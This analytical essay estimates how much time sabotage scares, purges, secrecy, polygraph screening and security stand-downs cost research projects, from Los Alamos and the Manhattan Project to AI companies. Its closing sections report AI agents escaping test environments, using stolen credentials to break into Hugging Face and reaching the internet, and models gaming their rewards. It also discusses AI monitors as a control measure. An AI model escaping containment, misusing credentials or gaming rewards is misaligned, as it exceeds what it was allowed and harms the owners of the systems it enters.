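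Hymans's evidence has some weaknesses. He compares only 17 projects, and the later ones differ from the earlier ones in more than management. For instance, many of the countries with later projects had less industry. He admits that the quality of a state's institutions is hard to measure, and there is a danger of judging it by the results, by assuming that any dictatorship that gets the bomb must have respected its scientists. In 2012 he used North Korea's feeble nuclear tests of 2006 and 2009 as an example of bungling, but the country later carried out far more powerful tests under the same kind of government. His theory can accommodate this if Kim left the technical decisions to his engineers. The honours he gave them are consistent with that but don't prove it.

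Iraq shows that a purge can damage a technical project, though not that sabotage causes purges. Israel reportedly planted explosives on a reactor core bound for Iraq while it was in a French port in the 1970s, but Hymans does not connect this with the purge that followed. He attributes the dismissals and arrests before 1981 to one of Saddam's periodic fits.

An attack ended that purge. Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear scientist, was under house arrest for objecting to the jailing of a colleague. After Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor in June 1981, Saddam released him and put him in charge of a dedicated weapons project. The bombing also stirred the scientists' national pride, and the work went well for a few years.

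Hymans concludes that bombing laboratories or killing scientists is a "loser's bet", because it unites scientists with leaders they would otherwise resent. He places Stuxnet on the boundary between sanctions and violent attacks, and says governments should use such sabotage only after very careful thought. His theory gives a reason to distinguish hidden sabotage from violent attacks more sharply than he does. A bombing is obviously the work of a foreign enemy, whereas hidden sabotage looks like incompetence and can lead a bullying leader to bully more. If the sabotage is exposed, the effect could reverse, because everyone would then have a common enemy. That unity may not last, however, since Iraq's enthusiasm after the Osiraq attack faded under Kamel.

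### What seems to make the difference

| Target | Mistrust beforehand | What leaders could do to suspects | What people could examine | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilaya III | Strong, especially of educated recruits | Torture and kill them | Accusations and confessions | Mass purge |
| CIA | Strong in Angleton's staff | Block careers, dismiss people | Defectors' claims | Mole hunt lasting years |
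| Vietnamese forces | Unclear | Punish them severely | Burst weapons | Some worry, no known purge |
| Hezbollah | Strong fear of Israeli spying | Punish them severely | Exploded devices | Abandoned its equipment |
| North Korea's missile programme | Strong throughout the state | Execute them | Test data and, sometimes, wreckage | Reported search, honours, new engine |

Prior mistrust determines both whom people suspect and how strongly. Léger did not have to persuade Mahiouz that students from Algiers were dangerous, and Golitsyn's claims fit the suspicions of James Angleton, whose friend had betrayed him. But mistrust alone can't be enough to make a target turn on itself, because it was also strong in North Korea, where the missile engineers seem to have escaped the worst of it.

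The leaders' power to punish affects how far a search can go. Angleton could ruin a career, but he could not torture people into confessing, and his colleagues could eventually have him removed. In Wilaya III, those running the search could kill anyone who objected. Kim had even more power, which suggests that what a leader chooses to do matters as much as his power.

Whether people can explain a failure may matter more. When a pager explodes or a rifle bursts, people look to the equipment and its supplier. Rocket engineers can compare test data with a design and try another engine. Mahiouz had only what suspects said about one another, and no test could clear an innocent person. Gradual failures of machines known to be unreliable, as at Natanz, fall between these cases. Engineers can take measurements, but a manager can still blame almost anyone, and one official claimed that Iran did dismiss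 people over the failures there.

How hard people are to replace affects the damage a purge does more than its likelihood. Wilaya III killed many of its educated members, who were scarce in the mountains, and the CIA sidelined some of its Russian speakers. Saddam locked up his best nuclear scientist and released him only when he needed him, though a sensible leader would protect people who are hard to replace.

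These comparisons can suggest conditions but can't rank them, because there are few cases and they differ in many ways at once. The cases are also unusual. Historians know about la bleuite because so many people died, and about Angleton's suspects because Congress and journalists took up their cause. Even if nine out of ten targets just replaced a faulty part and carried on, most of the books would still be about the tenth. In closed states the bias can run the other way, because they can hide a purge as well as a calm repair.

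Members of armed groups and spy agencies use false names, keep few records and can rarely check what a colleague was doing last month. Laboratories have logbooks, repeated measurements and colleagues who understand the work, so false accusations should be easier to disprove there, if the person in charge is willing to listen to the engineers. But training a missile or centrifuge designer may take years, while a guerrilla commander can train a new rifleman in weeks. So a laboratory may be less likely to turn on itself than the FLN was, but lose more time for each person it drives out.

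## What do secrecy, vetting and spy hunts cost a research organisation?

Even a laboratory that never purges anyone loses time to security. People wait for permits, sign disks in and out, sit through interviews, and sometimes can't read a colleague's results. A security drag of *d* stretches *T* months of full-speed work to *T* / (1 − *d*), so the time it adds is:

*T* × *d* / (1 − *d*)

A 10 per cent drag adds 2.7 months to a 24-month project, and a 30 per cent drag adds 10.3. Tripling the drag nearly quadruples the delay because the drag also slows work during the added months.

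A stand-down, like a repair, delays a project only once. A halt of *L* months causes the same delay as a permanent drag that slows work by a fraction *d* = *L* / (*R* + *L*), where *R* is the number of months of full-speed work left. With 24 months of work left, a drag of 7.7 per cent causes as much delay as a two-month halt. With six months left, the equivalent drag is 25 per cent. A manager who reopens quickly under strict new rules may therefore lose more time than one who keeps the project shut for another month, solves the problem and goes back to the old rules.

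The value of *d* is hard to know. An hour of security procedures takes up an eighth of an eight-hour day, but it delays the project only if other people are waiting for the work it displaces, and a manager may be able to hire more staff to make up the hours. Counting hours also misses the ideas that two people could have had together if the rules hadn't kept them apart.

### Why a spy hunt mostly catches loyal people

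The US Department of Energy has used polygraphs (lie detectors) to screen staff at its nuclear laboratories. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examines such screening in a hypothetical organisation of 10,000 people, ten of them spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means the test would rate a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person nine times out of ten. The committee thought real screening was less accurate.

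| How the examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Chance that a person who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| To spare loyal staff | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

The first setting fails only 16 per cent of loyal people, but there are 999 of them for every spy, so about 200 innocent people fall under suspicion for each spy caught. The second setting lets eight of the ten spies pass. A better test would help, but the committee found that the rarity of spies matters far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold examiners choose. If half of the 10,000 people were guilty, as might be true of suspects in a criminal inquiry, then on either setting at least 83 per cent of those who failed would be guilty.

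The committee did not convert these errors into lost time, but we can make a rough estimate. If all 1,606 people who fail on the first setting stop work until investigators clear them, and that takes a month each, the organisation loses about 1.3 per cent of its year's work. If it takes six months, the loss is 8 per cent. Even a poor test therefore does limited harm when the inquiries are short. The loss is much larger if the suspects include the only people who understand a vital method, or if colleagues avoid them after they return.

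Doctors often follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but the National Research Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. It advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. A pass can also mislead, since a trained spy may know how to beat the test. Aldrich Ames passed two polygraphs while he was selling the CIA's secrets to Moscow.

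A project that has found real sabotage may be in a better position, because the evidence can narrow the search. Suppose that only 20 people had access to the damaged machine and one of them is guilty. On the first setting, about three innocent people would fail, and the saboteur would have an 80 per cent chance of failing, so anyone who failed would have roughly a one in five chance of being guilty. Failing would still be a bad reason to dismiss someone, but investigators can check four or five people thoroughly and quickly. This helps only if the saboteur is an insider. If the attacker worked through infected equipment, as at Natanz, everyone the investigators accuse may be innocent.

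The committee also thought that screening probably deters some people from spying and leads others to confess, because they believe the test works. These benefits could justify a test that fails very few people, and several agencies seemed to set theirs that way. But the committee warned that loyal employees may become anxious and less productive, that some may resign, and that good candidates may never apply. It had no measurements of how often any of this happens. In 2001, while the committee was still at work, Congress told the Department of Energy to set up a new polygraph programme that took account of the committee's findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding the screening to abolishing it.

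### The Los Alamos stand-down

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs and maintains American nuclear weapons, stopped most of its work on 16 July 2004. Nine days earlier, its staff had reported two classified computer disks missing. On 14 July, a laser had partly blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Investigators later established that the disks had never been made. Someone had entered inventory numbers for them, and employees had falsified the records to hide the mistake.

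The best account of the halt is *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Managers divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities and graded them by risk. Nearly all of the 341 low-risk activities, such as administration and unclassified computing, had resumed by mid-August. Most of the 18 riskiest resumed between October and February. A few that had continued under special supervision did not return to normal until May 2005, ten months after the halt began.

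Nobody knows what the shutdown cost, because the laboratory did not record how many hours people spent on it. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratory, asked employees to correct their timesheets, the laboratory replied that this would take more than 16,000 hours. The laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million by combining wages with managers' guesses about how their staff divided their time. The Government Accountability Office put it at about $155 million with support costs included. The NNSA calculated an upper bound of $370 million by treating each unit as idle until its last activity had restarted. The laboratory spent about $2 billion a year, so these figures equal roughly three, four and ten weeks of spending.

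Ten weeks' spending does not mean that every project finished ten weeks late. Some scientists used the halt to write papers or catch up on neglected work, while others waited for months. GAO collected the effects on individual programmes:

| Work affected | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refurbishing the W76 warhead | Los Alamos | Final design review three months late; first production date unchanged |
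| Repairs to an X-ray facility for weapons tests | Los Alamos | Restarted almost two months late |
| Trial of equipment for dismantling the plutonium cores of weapons | Los Alamos | Up to 18 months late, at a cost of $14 million |
| Annual checks on detonators | Lawrence Livermore | Probably a year late |
| Hazard studies for two weapons | Pantex | About three and six months late |
| Neutron generators | Sandia | 300 not made, for want of a part |

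The last three rows show how a halt at one laboratory can delay work elsewhere. Livermore, Pantex and Sandia had not stopped all their work, but they needed parts or data from Los Alamos. The delay at Pantex arose mainly because people could not access information on classified disks. The Air Force also could not talk to Los Alamos engineers about a faulty component that manufacturers were recalling, which contributed to a four-month delay in building satellite sensors.

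Despite all this, the weapons programmes moved only one major delivery date, and almost all of them had caught up by the end of September 2005. They caught up by dropping less important tests and giving scientists less time to analyse results. In effect they accepted more risk to avoid delay, because an unexpected test result would have left little time to change a design. The claim that they caught up comes from managers at the laboratory and the NNSA, who had reason to present the recovery favourably.

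Managers limited the delay by allowing urgent work to continue under supervision, including a shipment of nuclear fuel to France. Officials said that missing the shipment would have set a programme back several years and cost another $1 billion. A threatened organisation can therefore hold a long stand-down without a long delay if it has decided beforehand which work must not stop.

Only part of the shutdown's cost was due to the two imaginary disks. The director also had in mind the student's injury and the 98 safety, security and environmental incidents that the laboratory had recorded in a year. One of its nuclear facilities had already stopped many operations a week earlier. The Department of Energy's order of 23 July is a better guide to the cost of the disk scare alone. It halted work with such disks at all the department's sites until they had completed an inventory, and almost all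 of them resumed within six weeks. The sites other than Los Alamos reported costs totalling $13.2 million, though they used different methods and several reported nothing.

Some of the cost lasted beyond the halt. Los Alamos gathered its remaining 20,000 disks and drives into 20 guarded libraries, where specialists counted them every day. In February 2005 the NNSA allowed weekly counts instead. These storage and counting rules are an example of security drag, and such rules are rarely relaxed so soon after a scare. There is no figure for the time scientists spent fetching disks from the libraries.

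During the halt, the laboratory's teams did find over 3,400 safety and security problems, and they had to fix more than 400 of them before work could resume. But at least three serious safety incidents followed within about a year. In 2006 a contract employee removed classified information from the site, according to the GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008).

The Los Alamos case shows that a false alarm can stop a large laboratory for weeks and parts of it for months. A real attack might stop work for longer, because an inventory could not end the matter by proving that nothing was missing. But Los Alamos was working in peacetime, under a contract that reimbursed nearly all its costs. A project in a race would have stronger reasons to grant exceptions and restart work.

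### Szilard's eighteen months

The largest claim about delay caused by secrecy concerns the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In December 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard told a Senate committee that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by 18 months. Leviero reported in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea* that Szilard complained American scientists had been unable to put "2 and 2" together. The Associated Press quoted Szilard's "best guess" that the bomb could have been ready around the spring of 1944.

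Szilard had explained the mechanism earlier, in notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research. *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944) describes two groups at Columbia University. Szilard and Enrico Fermi studied fission, while Harold Urey studied ways to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. From the autumn of 1940, the rules forbade such groups to exchange views freely. Szilard's group had made the necessary nuclear measurements, but did not realise that a bomb made from the separated uranium would be light. A few British physicists, who could discuss both subjects, did realise this, and their government told Washington in mid-1941.

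If Szilard was right, the rule delayed an idea by about nine months, half his figure of 18. Having the idea nine months earlier might not have brought the bomb forward by that much. Szilard himself says the scientists had too little money until December 1941, so even if they had understood the bomb sooner, they might not have been able to build the plants. Timid administration also played a part. When the physicist Mark Oliphant came from Britain in August 1941 to ask why the Americans had not responded to British reports, he found Lyman Briggs, the chairman of their uranium committee, had locked the reports in his safe.

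The most important loss in Szilard's account came before the army was in charge, although newspapers blamed the army for the delay. By his dates, the War Department began to take over the work in July 1942. General Leslie Groves, who became publicly associated with compartmentalisation, took command that September.

Many of the other losses in the notes have little to do with secrecy. Szilard says that four months were wasted because officials chose an engineering firm that the scientists knew to be unsuitable. Eugene Wigner, who designed the water-cooled reactor that the project eventually adopted, struggled to get even one engineer to help him. These complaints are about managers ignoring expert advice, which can happen in a project with no secrets. Szilard also underestimated the methods that managers chose. He gave the big water-cooled reactors hardly more than an even chance of running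 for a reasonable time and doubted that the gas-diffusion plant for separating uranium had better odds, but both worked.

Taken literally, a loss of 18 months between the autumn of 1940 and the first test in July 1945 would mean that secrecy reduced the project's speed by nearly a third. But the delay may not be spread evenly, because a missed idea may cause no delay for years and then a long one, all because one conversation did not take place. The delay from compartmentalisation is therefore hard to estimate in advance. Szilard wrote that nobody can tell beforehand who will invent the method that makes the old ones obsolete, so he wanted large groups of scientists to have the basic facts.

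Groves believed the opposite. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he wrote that people should know what they needed for their own jobs and nothing more, and that this made the project more efficient by keeping them to their work. He had a broader view of the project than Szilard. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) says Groves understood that the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many critical components. A pipefitter at a uranium plant did not need to know about bomb physics, and the project employed far more such workers than physicists.

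In practice Groves accepted exceptions. The Nuclear Museum says nobody could travel between sites without his permission, but at Los Alamos the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly colloquia where senior scientists could discuss one another's problems. This arrangement fits both men's arguments, since secrecy between a factory and a laboratory may do much less harm than secrecy between two people working on halves of the same problem.

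The Manhattan Project can't be compared with a version that had no compartments, but the physicist Richard Feynman described a before-and-after comparison within one small group in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below* (1975). Young army technicians were running calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and they finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to tell them, and they finished nine problems in the next three months. Their rate rose ninefold, but they had also had more practice and had worked out how to run several problems at once. Feynman thought they invented the better methods because they finally understood what the work was for. His account covers a single team and was given 30 years later, but it suggests that secrecy can affect effort as well as the flow of information.

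### Secret patents and frightened scientists

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, which stopped inventors from publishing their inventions or filing for patents abroad. The government lifted nearly all of the orders when the war ended. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross found that firms moved their patenting away from the fields where the orders were common, and that the shift lasted until at least 1960. The orders did keep sensitive technology out of public view, but they also held back commercial use and made it harder for others to build on the inventions.

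This study is stronger evidence than Szilard's best guess because it covers thousands of inventions and compares fields that the orders affected to different degrees. But patents don't measure how fast a project reaches its goal. The orders might not have slowed a radar laboratory that had access to the secret inventions, even if they greatly hindered outside inventors. Firms may also have kept inventing in those fields without filing patents. The study is more informative about a country's technology over 15 years than about a two-year project that draws mainly on its own staff.

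Two American campaigns that began in 2018 provide evidence about the effects of suspicion. Under the China Initiative, the Justice Department set out to prosecute economic espionage and theft of technology for China's benefit, though many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese jobs or funding. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the country's medical research, asked universities to investigate grant holders who might have hidden foreign ties. The journal *Science* reported that by 2023 the NIH had named 246 scientists to their universities, and 103 of them had lost their jobs. Some of the scientists had indeed broken the disclosure rules, but failing to report a grant is very different from spying.

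*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024), by the economist Ruixue Jia and her colleagues, looked for wider effects of the NIH investigations. It compared American life scientists who had written papers with researchers in China with those who had worked with researchers in other foreign countries, before and after the investigations began. The first group's publications and citations both fell relative to the second's. Because both groups had worked with foreigners, a general decline in international research can't easily explain the difference. But the study doesn't cleanly separate the effect of fear from that of losing useful partners, and the pandemic disrupted work with China more than work with some other countries.

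Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Nearly three-quarters said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and about six in ten had considered leaving the country. Frightened people may have been more willing to answer, and many who consider leaving stay. Even so, the survey shows that fear had spread far beyond the few hundred people under investigation. The calculation for polygraph tests counts lost work only for people who fail, so it leaves out the effects of this wider fear.

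These campaigns singled out people by their connections to one country, as Angleton's investigators did with Russian speakers. A project under attack from a known rival might do the same, and could lose its best people if many of them came from the rival's country. Its staff might accept searches and interviews more readily than university staff if they had seen the damage, and those under suspicion might find it harder to leave for a similar job. Neither study measured how staff behave after real sabotage.

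### What security saves

People who defend strict security can fairly object that this count of losses leaves out the damage it prevents. A project can compare the two in months. If a 10 per cent drag adds 2.7 months to a 24-month project, and a successful attack would delay it by eight months, the security makes up for the time it takes only if it lowers the chance of such an attack by at least 33 percentage points, for example from 50 per cent to 17. That is impossible for a project that faces little danger, but it may be easy for one that expects repeated attacks, particularly if some of the measures also prevent accidents.

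Staff complaints are a poor guide to whether the rules are worthwhile. A 2001 report to the management of Los Alamos found that employees saw excessive safety, security and environmental rules as an obstacle to their science. Officials told GAO that the real problem was a long-standing belief that such precautions were unnecessary. Scientists experience the delays every day but rarely see the thefts and injuries that the rules prevent. Officials may have the opposite bias, because a leak, unlike a slow experiment, would end their careers.

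Theft has to be weighed separately from sabotage, because a stolen design helps a rival without delaying its owner. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed vetting, joined the open discussions at Los Alamos and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The historian David Holloway estimates that without spies the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb in 1951 or 1952 instead of 1949. If tighter compartments at Los Alamos had stopped Fuchs but delayed the American bomb by six months, the United States would have gained a longer lead over the Soviet Union but would have had to wait six more months for the bomb during a world war. Whether security was worth the delay depended on which mattered more, and in 1944 Groves and Oppenheimer had good reason to care most about speed.

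Some secrets barely slow the organisation that keeps them. Szilard, who later attacked secrecy inside the project, campaigned in 1939 and 1940 to keep research on chain reactions out of the journals. The Americans withheld several results, including Fermi's measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, misled by their own measurement, relied on heavy water instead and never had enough of it. Historians disagree about how much the missing paper mattered, since some Germans suspected that impurities had spoiled their graphite. But withholding Fermi's result did not slow the Americans down, because those who needed it already had it.

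## How much time do AI companies lose to security scares?

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of an AI model. This is the clearest public case of sabotage inside an AI company, but many of the details come from rumours. The company confirmed the dismissal only on 19 October, after the story had spread on Chinese social media. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* reports that the intern worked on an advertising technology team.

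Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* recounts rumours that the intern resented how the team shared out its resources and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. The headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* (2024) puts the damage at $10 million. ByteDance called the reported losses exaggerated but gave no figure, and said that neither the project nor its businesses had suffered. According to Computing's *ByteDance fires intern for sabotage of AI project*, it also denied that he had disrupted 8,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that train AI models.

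That November the Chinese newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* reported that ByteDance was suing him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. If a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, 8,000 of them cost about $384,000 a day, so $10 million would rent them for 26 days and $1.1 million for less than three. A company may not sue for its full loss, but the claim suggests a smaller loss than the rumours did. It is also hard to reconcile with ByteDance's statement that the project was unharmed, unless the company was claiming for wasted chip and staff time.

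ByteDance did not say how long its staff had searched for the cause. An unsigned letter posted online in October 2024 claimed that the interference had lasted two months and that nearly 30 people had lost most of a quarter's work. It also claimed that the intern had sat in on the meetings where his colleagues tried to find the fault. If so, the team was looking for a fault without knowing it was sabotage, as the operators at Natanz were before Stuxnet was discovered. But nobody has verified the letter, and the intern reportedly denied the accusation. Even if the letter is accurate, it does not separate the work lost to spoiled results from the time spent looking for the cause.

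ByteDance dismissed one person and told his university and other companies in the industry what he had done. There is no sign that it purged the team or stopped its other training runs.

### Hiding among ordinary faults

Large training runs break down often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training at Meta on 16,384 GPUs. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or nearly eight times a day, and Meta attributed over three-quarters of these stoppages to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The chips still did useful work more than 90 per cent of the time. Software restarted the run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. Newer systems lose even less time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97 per cent useful time over a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs.

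A saboteur who caused one extra stoppage a day in a run like Meta's would be hard to notice. If stoppages occur independently at an average of 7.8 a day, the daily number varies by chance by about √7.8, or 2.8. Over *n* days the saboteur adds *n* stoppages, while the total varies by chance by about 2.8√*n*. The extra stoppages reach twice that variation after about 31 days, so engineers would need a month of records to be fairly confident that something had changed.

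The saboteur would also achieve little. Meta's training run stopped 466 times, including planned stoppages, and lost less than 5.4 days in total. Each stoppage therefore wasted at most about 17 minutes on average, and one more each day would slow the training by little more than 1 per cent. This fits Rovner and colleagues' view that small acts of sabotage do little harm.

Tampering that doesn't stop a training run could do more damage. Six of Meta's stoppages came from silent data corruption, in which a chip makes an error without reporting it. Someone who altered a model's data, code or scoring might similarly make the model worse without stopping its training, and engineers would have many innocent explanations to consider before suspecting sabotage.

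*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, shows how common innocent faults can be. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The tasks and their scoring make up an RL environment. In April 2026 the company stopped changing its environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them, and found problems in over 10 per cent of those in use. Some tasks were broken, and others rewarded cheating. Reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms. Anthropic blamed fast growth and messy code, not sabotage, but a few deliberately altered tasks might have gone unnoticed among so many faulty ones.

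Frequent failure may also keep a company from panicking. In February, Anthropic's engineers noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. They discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, changed the environments and resumed. Engineers who restart runs every week have less reason to hide a fault than Iraq's frightened centrifuge team had, and their managers have less reason to look for a culprit.

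But a checkpoint helps only if engineers know roughly when the trouble began. Anthropic could see the unwanted behaviour in the model's notes and replies. A saboteur would presumably try to leave fewer signs.

### The halts of 2026

AI companies stopped work for longer in 2026, after their own models attacked other people's computers. In July, OpenAI was testing agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) when they escaped from their test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real systems during three tests because an outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet.

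No foreign saboteur caused any of these halts. They show how long AI companies stop work after losing confidence in their security, but companies might do more than stop work if an enemy attacked them.

| Company | What stopped | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack; signs that its next model could be a dangerous hacker |
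| OpenAI | Its largest RL run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of its models' hacking ability | Not stated; resumed by 31 August | The incidents disclosed on 30 July |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, and longer for some | The same |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A model gained limited internet access |
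| Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks from November | Precaution, with no incident |

OpenAI's first reaction was broader than the two-week pause suggests. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It gave safety research priority in moving to the more secure systems. Managers at Los Alamos had also reopened their laboratory one activity at a time, but they began with the safest work.

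The post admits to "great cost and delays to frontier research", but does not say by how many weeks the next model would be delayed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that outside experts estimated OpenAI had used $4 million to $15 million of computing to investigate the attack. The estimate leaves out the investigators' time and anything that idle researchers might have discovered.

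The hold on the largest run probably mattered more than the two-week pause. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack to 21 July. If the hold began that day, it lasted 38 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says the company had restarted this run but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

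Less than a month later, OpenAI paused training again after one of its research models used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, although OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

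Between 21 July and 1 October, OpenAI therefore paused some of its most advanced training for 25 of 72 days. If the large run was paused for the longest plausible time and stopped again in September, it lost 49 days. The company lost a much smaller share of its total working time, because other research and product work continued during the summer, according to Fortune. Researchers could also prepare data or analyse old results while they waited. How much the pauses delay the next model depends on whether it needed the paused runs.

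Anthropic's changes are harder to count because many began before the July incidents. In early April it decided that its models had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had finished by early summer. If all 150 were away for three months, they spent 450 engineer-months away from their usual work. Their absence mainly delayed new product features, which Anthropic had largely paused. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards. Anthropic does not say how many, but their absence could have delayed the next model much more than the product engineers' absence did.

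Anthropic moved the engineers before anyone had attacked it, only because it suspected that someone might. The move may have prevented a longer delay later, but only if an attack would otherwise have succeeded.

Anthropic's later delay was longer than either of OpenAI's general pauses. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of data. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* quotes him as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay. The delay therefore cannot count as time lost to a particular scare, although a year of incidents must have made the caution easier to justify.

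He also said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities. People who think sabotage strengthens its target could cite this as an example of what a halt can achieve. Some of those flaws might have let in an attacker who would have delayed the company by months. But the total is weak evidence of how much time Anthropic saved, because we can't tell from it how many of the flaws were serious or how many an attacker would have found.

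Both companies also wanted governments and the public to see them as responsible, which may have made them stop for longer than the security repairs required. Pressure from competitors encouraged shorter delays. Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones. UNN notes that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributes the shorter wait to investors and the race between companies.

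Real sabotage could take longer to diagnose. OpenAI and Anthropic knew which models had misbehaved and could read records of what the models had done. A company that found an altered file might not know who had changed it or what else that person had touched.

### Rules that remain after the halt

OpenAI resumed training under new rules, which may eventually delay it more than the halts did. One rule requires other AI systems to monitor OpenAI's most capable models whenever they use tools. The company estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing used for the monitored inference (running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights), though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work.

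This estimate gives a rough figure for security drag. If a fraction *s* of a project's computing is monitored inference, the same work needs 1 + 0.2*s* times as much computing. If *s* is a half, the work needs 10 per cent more, and a project that can't get more chips takes 10 per cent longer, which is a drag of about 9 per cent. Twenty weeks of work would take 22, a delay as long as OpenAI's two-week pause. A project that can buy more chips would spend more money instead of taking longer.

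Other security rules slow down staff rather than computing hardware. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights and blocked its computing clusters from sending data out by default. OpenAI now isolates risky work from the internet and from other internal networks. A researcher who used to download software in a minute may now have to wait for approval. Neither company has published how often researchers wait or for how long.

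AI companies had begun to divide their staff into compartments before these incidents. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted who could know about some of its projects. During the development of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, staff could discuss the work in shared offices only with colleagues who had also been admitted to the project. OpenAI tightened its security further after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, which OpenAI suspected had copied from its own. OpenAI feared theft, but a company that feared sabotage could introduce the same rules.

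These compartments did not cover the whole company. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes a shared store that held most of OpenAI's code. Five people familiar with the company said that anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

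Leaving the code open has advantages that Szilard would have recognised. Many AI researchers come from universities, and companies have kept an open culture partly to attract them and help them come up with ideas. Shared code also makes failures easier to diagnose, because an engineer whose run has failed can look at the other teams' work that it depends on. Restricting each team's code to that team removes some of an intruder's opportunities, but it also leaves fewer people able to spot what an intruder has changed.

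Managers may not accept much delay while their companies are racing one another. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Yet in August OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, one source told Reuters. Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026) calls them product engineers, and says they used OpenAI's own coding tool to investigate suspicious findings and prepare fixes. Either way, the engineers may have had little to do with training models.

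On 2 November OpenAI announced that it was preparing another such "security sprint". If sprints become regular, they will slow work permanently. For example, if a quarter of a company's engineers spent one month in every three on security, the company would lose about 8 per cent of its engineering time.

Companies could go much further than this. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND define five levels of security by the strongest attacker that each should be able to stop:

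| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who put limited effort into any one target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

At the fifth level, a company would keep its weights on completely isolated networks and inspect its equipment constantly. Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could reach this level yet, and that companies would need government help to do so. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, places its fictional leading company at only the second level in early 2026. No frontier company has worked at the fifth level, so any percentage for how much it would slow a company down is a forecast.

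The time lost would also depend on how a company divided access to its model's weights. Most engineers don't need to copy the weights, and could keep using the model through a controlled connection with little delay. The people who study or modify the weights directly would lose far more time, and they might be the few whose discoveries matter most.

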